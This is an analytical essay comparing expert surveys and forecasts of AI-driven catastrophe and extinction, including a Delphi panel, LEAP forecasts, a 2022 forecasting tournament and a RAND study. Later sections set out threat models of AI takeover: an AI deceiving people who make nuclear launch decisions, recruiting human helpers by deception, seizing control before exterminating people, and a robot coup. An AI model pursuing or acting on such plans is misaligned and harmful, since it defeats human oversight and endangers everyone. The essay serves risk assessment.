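| Totalitarianism | Mass unemployment leaves most people powerless ("Let Them Eat Cake") | 6 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | A company seizes power with an obedient superintelligence ("Authoritarian Pivotal Act") | 3 | 4 |
| War | The United States and China fight with weapons worse than nuclear ones ("The 60 Second War") | 4 | 9 |
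| War | A false alarm from an AI system leads to nuclear war ("Catalytic Conflict") | 5 | 7 |

### Infrastructure, unemployment and false information

In the infrastructure story, hackers working for a rogue state release a virus that rewrites its own code. They aim it at an enemy's financial system, where much of the equipment runs the same software, and within hours it spreads through the networks of AI services that the whole world depends on. Banking, health care, transport and defence all fail. The operators have no backup and can't find the fault, partly because the systems are too complicated for anyone to understand. The virus turns out to have exploited a flaw in chips from a manufacturer that supplies much of the world's advanced hardware, so the scenario combines a common-mode failure with a cascade.

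Martin gives this scenario a 4 for plausibility because people would have to be good enough at AI to automate nearly everything, yet careless enough to skip ordinary security practice. He adds that well-designed automation might be *less* brittle than what we have now. In support of the scenario, he cites research suggesting that for current types of language model there is always some input that makes them misbehave, and that the same input often works on several different models.

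His severity score, also 4, is based on an estimate that millions of people could die, about as many as in a major non-nuclear war. He calls extinction "very unlikely" because operators may have manual overrides, some places would be less affected, and people adapt. But he adds that a heavily automated economy would be easier for a hostile AI to seize, which makes this a risk factor for takeover.

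Martin's summary lists labour unrest under decay, but the unemployment story itself appears under totalitarianism. In that story, AI tools first help workers and then replace them. Most people live on a basic income funded by taxes on a tiny group of owners, who can easily avoid paying. Police and armies are automated too, so the poor have no way to put pressure on anyone. Some governments use drones against protesters.

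The unemployment scenario gets a 6 for plausibility, ahead of both wars. It depends on AI replacing most workers before some other disaster happens, and on governments failing to share out the proceeds, which Martin finds believable given how polarised politics has become. Its severity is 4. Martin finds it hard to see how the unrest could bring down civilisation, since a government with a fully automated economy could probably suppress it, but he worries that the arrangement might become permanent totalitarianism. Infrastructure failure also gets a 4, but that score reflects mass death that humanity would probably recover from, while here comparatively few people die and the danger is that nobody can ever change the system.

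Several stories involve false information. The one with the highest plausibility score, 7, describes a world full of cheap, unreliable AI in which people can no longer find out what is true and governments can't agree on what to do. Martin gives it the lowest severity score, 2, because he can't identify a way for it to cause mass death without some other disaster. The information story with a high severity score is "Hell on Earth", in which AI-tailored propaganda converts much of the world to a cruel ideology. It scores 8 because the suffering could be worse than extinction, even if not everyone dies. Its plausibility score is only 2 because it requires persuasion tools far more powerful than any Martin had evidence for, and a group determined to use them this way.

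### War, totalitarianism and the verdict on decay

Martin concludes that war is the biggest of the threats he considers, with high severity and moderate plausibility. Wars have killed enormous numbers of people before, and he can explain how particular technologies, such as AI-designed germs, would make the next one worse. The Center's summary, *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), adds that some of these weapons may be cheap to develop and hard to regulate. Martin rates totalitarianism moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, because totalitarian states have been rare and none has come close to ruling the world.

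Martin rates Decay as highly plausible but moderate to low in severity. He considers its harms diffuse, with no single point of failure, so he sees no clear path from them to an existential catastrophe, although they may make other catastrophes more likely. He makes an exception for the spread of cheap weapons, which he regards as close to war. In that scenario, terrorists with a stolen AI model release a virus that kills more than half of humanity.

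The argument is convincing for extinction, since something has to kill the last survivors and a general decline in trust won't. It is weaker for permanent disempowerment, because people could lose control of their future through many small steps, with no single failure responsible.

Martin's "high plausibility" label for the decay group also doesn't fit infrastructure, such as the power grid, very well. He gives Cascading Collapse a 4 for plausibility, the same as The 60 Second War and one less than Catalytic Conflict. The median score is 4.5 for both the decay group and the war group. The label does make sense for unreliable AI and overly powerful companies, which he considers likely extensions of current trends.

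### How much weight the scores can bear

Martin says that the scores come from "initial intuition and judgement" rather than rigorous analysis, and that he meant them as a guide to which scenarios deserve more research. The plausibility scores only rank the scenarios, so a score of 6 doesn't mean a scenario is twice as likely as one that scores 3, and multiplying the two columns doesn't give a risk.

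The severity scores look more like probabilities, but Martin doesn't use them consistently that way. On a scale where 10 is certain existential catastrophe, a 4 for Cascading Collapse should mean a chance of about 40%. Yet he writes elsewhere that this story seems unlikely to lead to existential catastrophe by itself, and he writes the same about the spread of cheap weapons, which he scores at 8. He seems to have often scored how terrible the events would be rather than how likely they are to be irreversible.

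A bigger problem is that the severity scores depend on how Martin wrote each story. The 60 Second War gets a 9 largely because he specified a war that is far worse than a nuclear one and wrecks the biosphere. In Cascading Collapse, the recovery is slow but successful. If he had imagined a virus that kept the power off for ten years, the severity score would presumably have gone up and the plausibility score down. The scores compare one bad war with one moderately bad blackout, and other versions of either are possible.

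Even so, some of the ranking would probably stay the same if the stories were rewritten. To make the blackout as deadly as the war, an author would have to add something that kills people who never depended on the grid, most naturally weapons or a hostile AI. Martin's own stories fit this pattern. The cheap-weapons story and The 60 Second War both include attacks on infrastructure and have high severity scores, but germs and other weapons cause most of the deaths in them.

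Martin excluded misaligned AI from all thirteen scores, though he thinks it plausibly accounts for most of the existential risk humanity faces.

### Christiano's own breakdown

Christiano, whose essay supplied two of the survey's scenarios, divided up his own 46% estimate in 2023. The largest part was 22% for takeover, made up of 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs go on to build.

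His examples of deaths without a takeover (9%) were more destructive wars and terrorism. Under the 15% for ruining the future in some other way, he mentioned humanity "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Damage to the information people rely on would fit there. He didn't list infrastructure collapse or mass unemployment, although either could be a step towards one of the outcomes he did list.

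More than half of his 46% p(doom), 26 points, is for futures that are ruined while most people are still alive. The other 20 points are his probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and takeover accounts for 11 of them. By "most humans" he meant more than 50%, so the chance of literal extinction within that decade must be lower than 20%. He commented that he considers the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, because nothing outside the system pushes things back on course when they go wrong in those ways.

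If we convert Christiano's numbers into shares of the total, as Clarke and colleagues asked their respondents to do, takeover accounts for 48%, deaths from war, terrorism and the like for 20%, and everything else for 33%. In the survey, the median respondent gave 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems gain control. Such a close match is partly luck, because the categories don't line up exactly and Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

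He also said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and that he had only thought about the other questions a bit in passing. One person who replied with their own breakdown put doom at 31% and assigned another 33% to outcomes outside their categories.

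## Expert panels that forecast harm by cause and size

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened and say what caused it. The answers estimate each cause's share of the total risk, but the total is unknown. Comparing mass job loss with an engineered pathogen also requires estimates of how likely each harm is and how large it would be. Two expert panels have since given such estimates.

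The first estimates appeared in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reported the views of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The specialists rated 24 kinds of harm over the five years to September 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are.

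Those numbers differ sharply from the result of AI Impacts' survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit. Much of the difference comes from what "catastrophic" covers.

### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgement in rounds. Participants answer alone, read the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. This lets people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior, and it clears up disagreements that came only from misreading the question. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. The experts didn't have to reach agreement, and at the end they still differed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are.

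The 24 domains come from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They include biased decisions, fraud, loss of privacy, pollution from data centres, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew, so some groups were small. Expertise was claimed by 66 people in inequality and unemployment, 71 in false information and 34 in environmental harm.

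For each domain, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm under each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so one expert may have pictured a few extra safety tests and another a strict licensing law.

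The severity scale defines each level for ten types of harm. The table shows four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Brief local power cut | Under $10,000 | At most moderately offensive |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | City-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million | False stories that affect thousands |
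| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation and unrest |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Several countries without power | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Civil wars, or people unable to tell what is true |

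The questionnaire has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The top level originally started at $10 billion, but people who tested the questionnaire objected that some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues then raised the top level's starting point to $100 billion but did not extend the level below it.

### The chance of catastrophe in each domain

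The next table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Two of the figures, 17% for environmental harm and 7% for false information after mitigation, come from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026).

| Domain | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
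| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |

Even with mitigations, five domains still exceed 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All the others end up between 5% and 10%, including deliberate disinformation, the loss of "consensus reality" (a shared sense of what is true), failures of unreliable AI systems, and failures that arise when many AI systems interact.

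"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves to other computers. The harm might come from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. The two categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both. The researchers therefore warn against combining the percentages into a single figure (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

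The exact order of the domains is uncertain too. The 95% intervals are 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. These intervals show how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate the experts are.

Saeri and colleagues rank the domains by average severity, so false information is among the study's five "most severe" risks even though misalignment and environmental harm have higher chances of catastrophe. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the average is found by multiplying each severity level, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts give a domain 13% for catastrophic, 37% for severe, 35% for substantial, 11% for minor and 4% for negligible. Its average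 is 3.44, the same as the score for false information. A domain can therefore rank high because experts feel sure it will do considerable damage, even if few expect a catastrophe.

It's also odd that the estimated chance of catastrophe after mitigation is at least 5% in all 24 domains, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. The experts may believe each of these risks is that high, or, when asked to spread 100 points over five boxes, they may have put a few in the last box out of habit. One participant noticed that their ratings had moved by about five points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of such a shift came from thinking in round numbers.

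### A catastrophe without deaths

A harm needs to reach the top level in only one of the ten columns to count as catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. A wave of layoffs that costs workers $100 billion and injures nobody is therefore in the same category as a virus that kills two million people.

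One of the experts who rated unemployment noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's pay, the loss would count as catastrophic on the scale, even though the same thing could happen in a future where humanity flourishes. That $100 billion loss would be less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

By other experts' calculations, AI was already causing losses at a catastrophic rate before the survey began. One spread the $100 billion threshold over the five years, which gives $20 billion a year, and wrote that scams using AI already cost more than that. Another, who rated cyberattacks, made the same calculation and reached the same conclusion, but added that the attacks were "likely recoverable if we prepare".

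Some comments on the information domains describe much graver outcomes. One participant wrote that a society without a shared reality loses "the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes". In that argument, false information makes some other disaster more likely. In the domain about loss of human agency, another participant gave catastrophe a 10% chance under business as usual because people might lose power gradually and never regain it. The averages combine answers like these with answers about scam losses.

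Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on money because it is easy to count, and that entries at the same level may not be equally bad. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths listed in the same row.

The panel's higher figure for inequality and unemployment (11% after mitigation) than for misalignment (9%) doesn't mean that it considers job loss deadlier than AI that turns against people. The harm counted in the first figure could be almost entirely lost wages. In the formula p = c × g × e, the Delphi percentages bear on whether large harms will occur, but they include no estimate of e, the chance that nobody survives.

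The same problem affects how Saeri and colleagues interpret the 10% line. They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, including those for dam safety. Such a risk is surely intolerable if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but this is much less obvious if it is a $100 billion loss spread across the world, since an ordinary recession can cost more.

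The study gives no figure for infrastructure failure because infrastructure isn't one of its 24 domains. A power cut across several countries appears only on the severity scale, as a possible result. Its causes fall under cyberattacks, security flaws, unreliable AI and interactions between AI systems. One expert thought catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components run critical national infrastructure without a backup. Another worried that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find a fault.

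### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Another panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answered questions about specific numbers of deaths. LEAP is a three-year survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and a sample of the general public.

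The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the main results. Participants estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters, who have a reputation for scepticism about AI risk, gave a higher figure than the experts.

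Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Mass unemployment and false information aren't among the leading causes, perhaps partly because the word "event" suits a crash or a blackout better than a slow rise in unemployment.

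This is the clearest sign so far that experts are thinking about infrastructure, but the question covered disasters that kill as few as 50 people, a threshold that a single airliner crash could meet. The answers don't show which causes the forecasters would name for a disaster millions of times larger.

LEAP also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years (over 800 million people at today's population). They did this under two scenarios for technical progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

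| AI kills over 10% of humanity (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk by 2050 and by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protections first. If that is right, one of the events in the 62% forecast could lower the chance of something worse.

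In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm might count as an AI catastrophe.

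The wave also included a question about democracy, which is relevant to the Delphi study's less tangible harms. The index that LEAP used classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that the number reaches four or more by 2040, and a 5% chance that it reaches five or more. Either outcome would be well short of the "global democratic collapse" in the top row of the Delphi scale, and LEAP's question allows ten more years. LEAP's experts would presumably give a global collapse by 2030 a very low probability.

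### Why the two panels seem to disagree

The Delphi study and LEAP overlap enough for a rough comparison. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave one chance in four that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. For the experts, the chance of an event by then is therefore about

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155

or roughly 15%. The same calculation gives 17.5% for the superforecasters. (These figures assume that the one in four refers to events before the end of 2050. If forecasters also had later events in mind, the result would be somewhat higher, though at most 25%.)

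That 15% covers any AI-driven event, whatever its cause. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone and 21.0% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, by a slightly earlier deadline. Taken literally, the two panels' forecasts can't both be right, because one cause of disaster can't be more likely than all causes together. The conflict is even greater because LEAP counts an event with 50 deaths, while the Delphi scale requires more than a million.

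The thresholds can still explain part of the gap, because LEAP asked about an event and the Delphi study asked about harm over five years. Thousands of separate scams can add up to $100 billion without any one of them being a major event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and even with slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. Five years at $25 billion would total $125 billion. Only part of that would be due to AI, but the FBI's figure also leaves out unreported losses and most of the world. A Delphi expert who added up the years could reasonably call this a catastrophe even if a LEAP forecaster reasonably concluded that no qualifying event had occurred.

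The Delphi scale also includes intangible harm. A total surveillance state is catastrophic on that scale, but LEAP would count it only if it involved an event with enough deaths or damage.

The panels also summarised their answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, while LEAP reports medians. In AI Impacts' survey, the mean was about three times the median. If the Delphi answers were similarly skewed, the median Delphi expert may have given dangerous capabilities well below 15%.

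Multiplying two medians, as in the calculation above, causes a further problem, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Forecaster | Event by 2050 | By 2031, if it happens | Event by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 62% | 10% | 6.2% |
| C | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 62% and 25%, the same as the LEAP experts', and their product is 15.5%. But for the same three people, the last column has a median of 7.5% and a mean of 19.6%. The real LEAP forecasters may have combined their answers differently, so the 15% could be too high or too low.

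Selection probably affects the forecasts as well. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated the domains they had chosen to work on. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% completed the survey. Someone who studies AI-enabled weapons may know more about them than others, but may also have entered the field because they were already worried. LEAP's panel was broader and included economists and people in industry.

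The difference in dates doesn't help explain the gap. LEAP's forecasts are more than half a year newer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. That shift should, if anything, have raised LEAP's numbers.

Either the difference between means and medians or accumulated financial losses might alone explain the gap, without anyone being wrong about AI. Selection probably contributes too, but measuring its share would require a survey that puts the same questions to both groups. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference.

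The difference is much larger for deaths on a huge scale. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%, depending on AI progress. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is at least 20 times as high, but it is not an estimate of mass death on that scale. Saeri and colleagues point out that their definition of catastrophe was far more lenient than the one used in forecasting tournaments.

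### The 2022 tournament and extinction

Neither panel's results include a separate figure for extinction. The best comparison is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so its forecasts predate the current wave of AI.

The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest experts in various fields. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and revised their forecasts over four stages, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median answers of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts.

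The tournament, like LEAP, defined catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. It defined extinction as AI reducing the population to fewer than 5,000 people. The table lists these forecasts and LEAP's from the least to the most severe harm.

| Harm caused by AI | Who answered | By about 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts, 2026 | about 15% | 62% | not asked |
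| Over 10% of humanity dies, slow progress | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies, rapid progress | LEAP experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

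Forecast probabilities fall steeply as the harm gets worse. LEAP's experts think a serious AI accident or attack by 2050 is more likely than not, but even if AI progresses rapidly, they consider the death of a tenth of humanity about a twelfth as likely. The AI experts surveyed in 2022 considered extinction between four and five times less likely than a loss of life on that scale. These ratios shouldn't be multiplied together because the groups and dates differ, but every group that answered more than one question gave lower probabilities to worse harms.

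Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough value for e, which rises with longer horizons. For the superforecasters, it is 1% for catastrophes by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. For the AI experts, it is about 6%, 22% and 25%. These ratios of medians have the problems described above, but the pattern suggests that both groups expected catastrophes later in the century to be harder to survive, presumably because the AI involved would be more capable.

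The forecasts also give an AI catastrophe a higher chance of ending in extinction than one caused by nuclear weapons or engineered germs. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, against 2.13% for AI. They put extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%, a fifth of the figure for AI. About one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would therefore end in extinction, compared with more than one in six for AI. For engineered germs, which a separate survey covered after the tournament, the figures were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, or one in 80. If these forecasters were right, AI ranks second of the three for catastrophe but first for extinction because a larger share of AI catastrophes would kill everyone, just as the rarer pandemic overtook the power failure in the invented example earlier.

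It is unclear how far to trust such small numbers. The superforecasters earned their record mainly on political and economic questions that resolved soon afterwards, and nobody has checked their accuracy over decades. Because rewards had to be given out before 2100, the tournament scored long-range forecasts by how well each person predicted the other participants' answers. People who did this well also tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole. People who judge others' opinions well may also judge risk well. But the top fifth was five people, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters may have scored well because they form a small community whose members already knew one another's views.

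Part of the disagreement was about whether very advanced AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or had transformed the world just as deeply. Under that assumption, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Superforecasters who have become more confident since 2022 that such AI is coming should therefore have raised their estimates, even if they still think people would probably survive it.

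Further discussion did not resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people from the two sides. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

In the tournament's written arguments, participants who thought extinction plausible mentioned biological weapons, nuclear weapons, swarms of microscopic robots, technologies not yet invented, and attacks on supply chains. Only the attacks on supply chains resemble infrastructure failure, and the list doesn't include job loss or false information. Some participants added that people would hand AI control of critical systems because it would be much more efficient, which would make infrastructure a source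 of power for a hostile AI.

The sceptics replied that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically. Millions of people live in very remote places, they argued, and an AI would have little reason to put so much effort into hunting them down. Their opponents answered that an AI might instead use up the resources people need to live, or change the environment until humans could no longer survive in it.

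## Feasibility studies of whether AI could kill everyone

Sceptics in the 2022 tournament argued that even a very capable AI would struggle to kill the last few million people. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined that claim in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked only whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would ever try.

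Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by working through nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate, counting only outcomes that left nobody alive.

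The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because almost any story about future technology contains a doubtful step. Failing to refute it would therefore be weak evidence that people are safe, and Vermeer doesn't claim that they are. When asked whether AI will one day kill us all, he answers that "it is not absurd to say it could".

### What it would take to leave nobody alive

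Nine countries own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that humanity would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of them. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, the warheads couldn't contaminate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

That finding is about survival and doesn't address how easily AI could start a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways RAND considered: a government could build AI into its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could break into the weapons systems itself. RAND rates the last two as serious risks, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). RAND's reassurance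 about nuclear weapons therefore comes almost entirely from a low e, the pathway formula's term for the chance that nobody survives.

Engineered disease worried the team more. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99% of a world population of 8.2 billion would leave

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 people

or "more than 800,000", as Vermeer puts it. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually repopulate the Earth. To get below the 5,000 survivors that the 2022 tournament used as its threshold for extinction, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

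Where the survivors live matters too. If everyone had the same one-in-10,000 chance of surviving, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. Many of those survivors would be alone, without the skills or tools to feed themselves. An island that the disease never reached would keep its whole population, along with its families, boats and farms, however lethal the disease was elsewhere.

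RAND's conclusion depends on those islands and other isolated communities. The team thinks engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help it spread around the world quickly. But communities would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. The team couldn't determine whether engineered disease is a likely route to extinction, and couldn't rule it out.

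RAND dismissed ordinary climate change as a cause of extinction because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and RAND concluded that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that it's unclear how AI would be instrumental. Whoever was responsible, whether people or an AI, would have to run chemical production on a huge scale and hide its purpose from governments and international monitors.

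RAND also considered combined threats. A less lethal disease could still lead to extinction if nuclear strikes followed on the places where people had survived. A small population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters, and RAND warns of a high risk of extinction even if the number of survivors is viable at first. So 800,000 survivors might not be enough, particularly if they were still under attack.

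### The four things an AI would need

The team identified four things an AI would need in all three scenarios. Vermeer writes that the AI's attempt would fail if any one were missing.

| Requirement | Why the AI would need it |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Each scenario takes a long series of deliberate steps, so none could happen by accident |
| Control of key physical systems | Software has to act through factories, weapons or machines to kill anyone |
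| Human help, obtained by persuasion or deception | People would have to do some of the work and fail to notice or report its purpose |
| The ability to keep going without people | The last survivors would still be alive after the society that runs the power stations had collapsed |

In these scenarios, the AI uses infrastructure and false information to help it kill people by other means. The physical systems it controls could include a chemical plant or a weapons network. It uses false information to win helpers and hide what it is doing. In RAND's nuclear scenario, this might be propaganda about an enemy or faked technical signals. The last survivors die of disease, heat or weapons, rather than from a power cut or a false story.

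Popular accounts tend to mix the two levels. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a cyberattack that cripples humanity's infrastructure alongside biological and chemical weapons, as alternative actions a rogue AI might take.

A cyberattack on the power grid might even protect people from the AI that launched it. RAND points out that if a pandemic killed enough of the workforce, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. An attack on the grid would presumably have the same effect. If an AI cut off the world's electricity before it could run and repair its own supply, it would shut itself down while billions of people were still alive.

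The four requirements aren't independent, because an AI that can carry out long plans on its own is likely to be better at running machinery and deceiving people too. Vermeer accepts that someone could build a system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He would rather cut the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve monitoring for pandemics, which would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

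### The objection that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that RAND had answered the wrong question. It argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 Dutch people. In the group's view, an AI could likewise take control by showing that resistance was hopeless, and could then cause human extinction by any method and over any length of time.

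The group also objects that RAND considered only three methods, when a system much cleverer than RAND's researchers might use others. It questions RAND's view that spreading a disease widely enough would take either human helpers or generally capable robots. The group replies that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire people in the meantime.

RAND and the reply disagree less about human help than the reply suggests, since RAND lists it as a separate requirement. RAND also assumed that an AI would have to pursue survivors rather than leave them alone, and counted the difficulty of doing so as a reason to expect failure. One commenter on the reply defended RAND similarly, saying that it had deliberately considered only techniques for killing everyone and that raising loss of control changed the standard by which it was being judged.

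The point about robots is stronger, though it matters most for the final stage. People hired by an AI would die with everyone else, or stop helping once they realized what they were part of. To keep running without them, the AI would need machines that can generate power, make spare parts and repair one another. RAND's conclusion that the infrastructure would fail applies to the present, when people do nearly all of that work.

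People might remove this obstacle themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that work against their developers, described how this could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his scenario, the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and then the robots take over. He calls this a "sudden robot coup" and says it wouldn't require very superhuman abilities. Military rivalry would already have met much of RAND's second and fourth requirements.

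The Rotterdam example supports the claim that a takeover could succeed with few deaths, but it gives little support to the claim that extinction would follow. The Dutch could expect that most of them would survive an occupation, and most did. People who learned that their new rulers meant to exterminate them would have much less reason to surrender.

Still, the group is right about the order of events. RAND considered an AI that tries to kill everyone while people can still fight back and its own electricity might fail. An AI that had already taken over and had its own industry would face neither problem, and could take centuries to kill everyone. RAND's study is therefore better evidence about an attack on a functioning world than about what would happen after a takeover.

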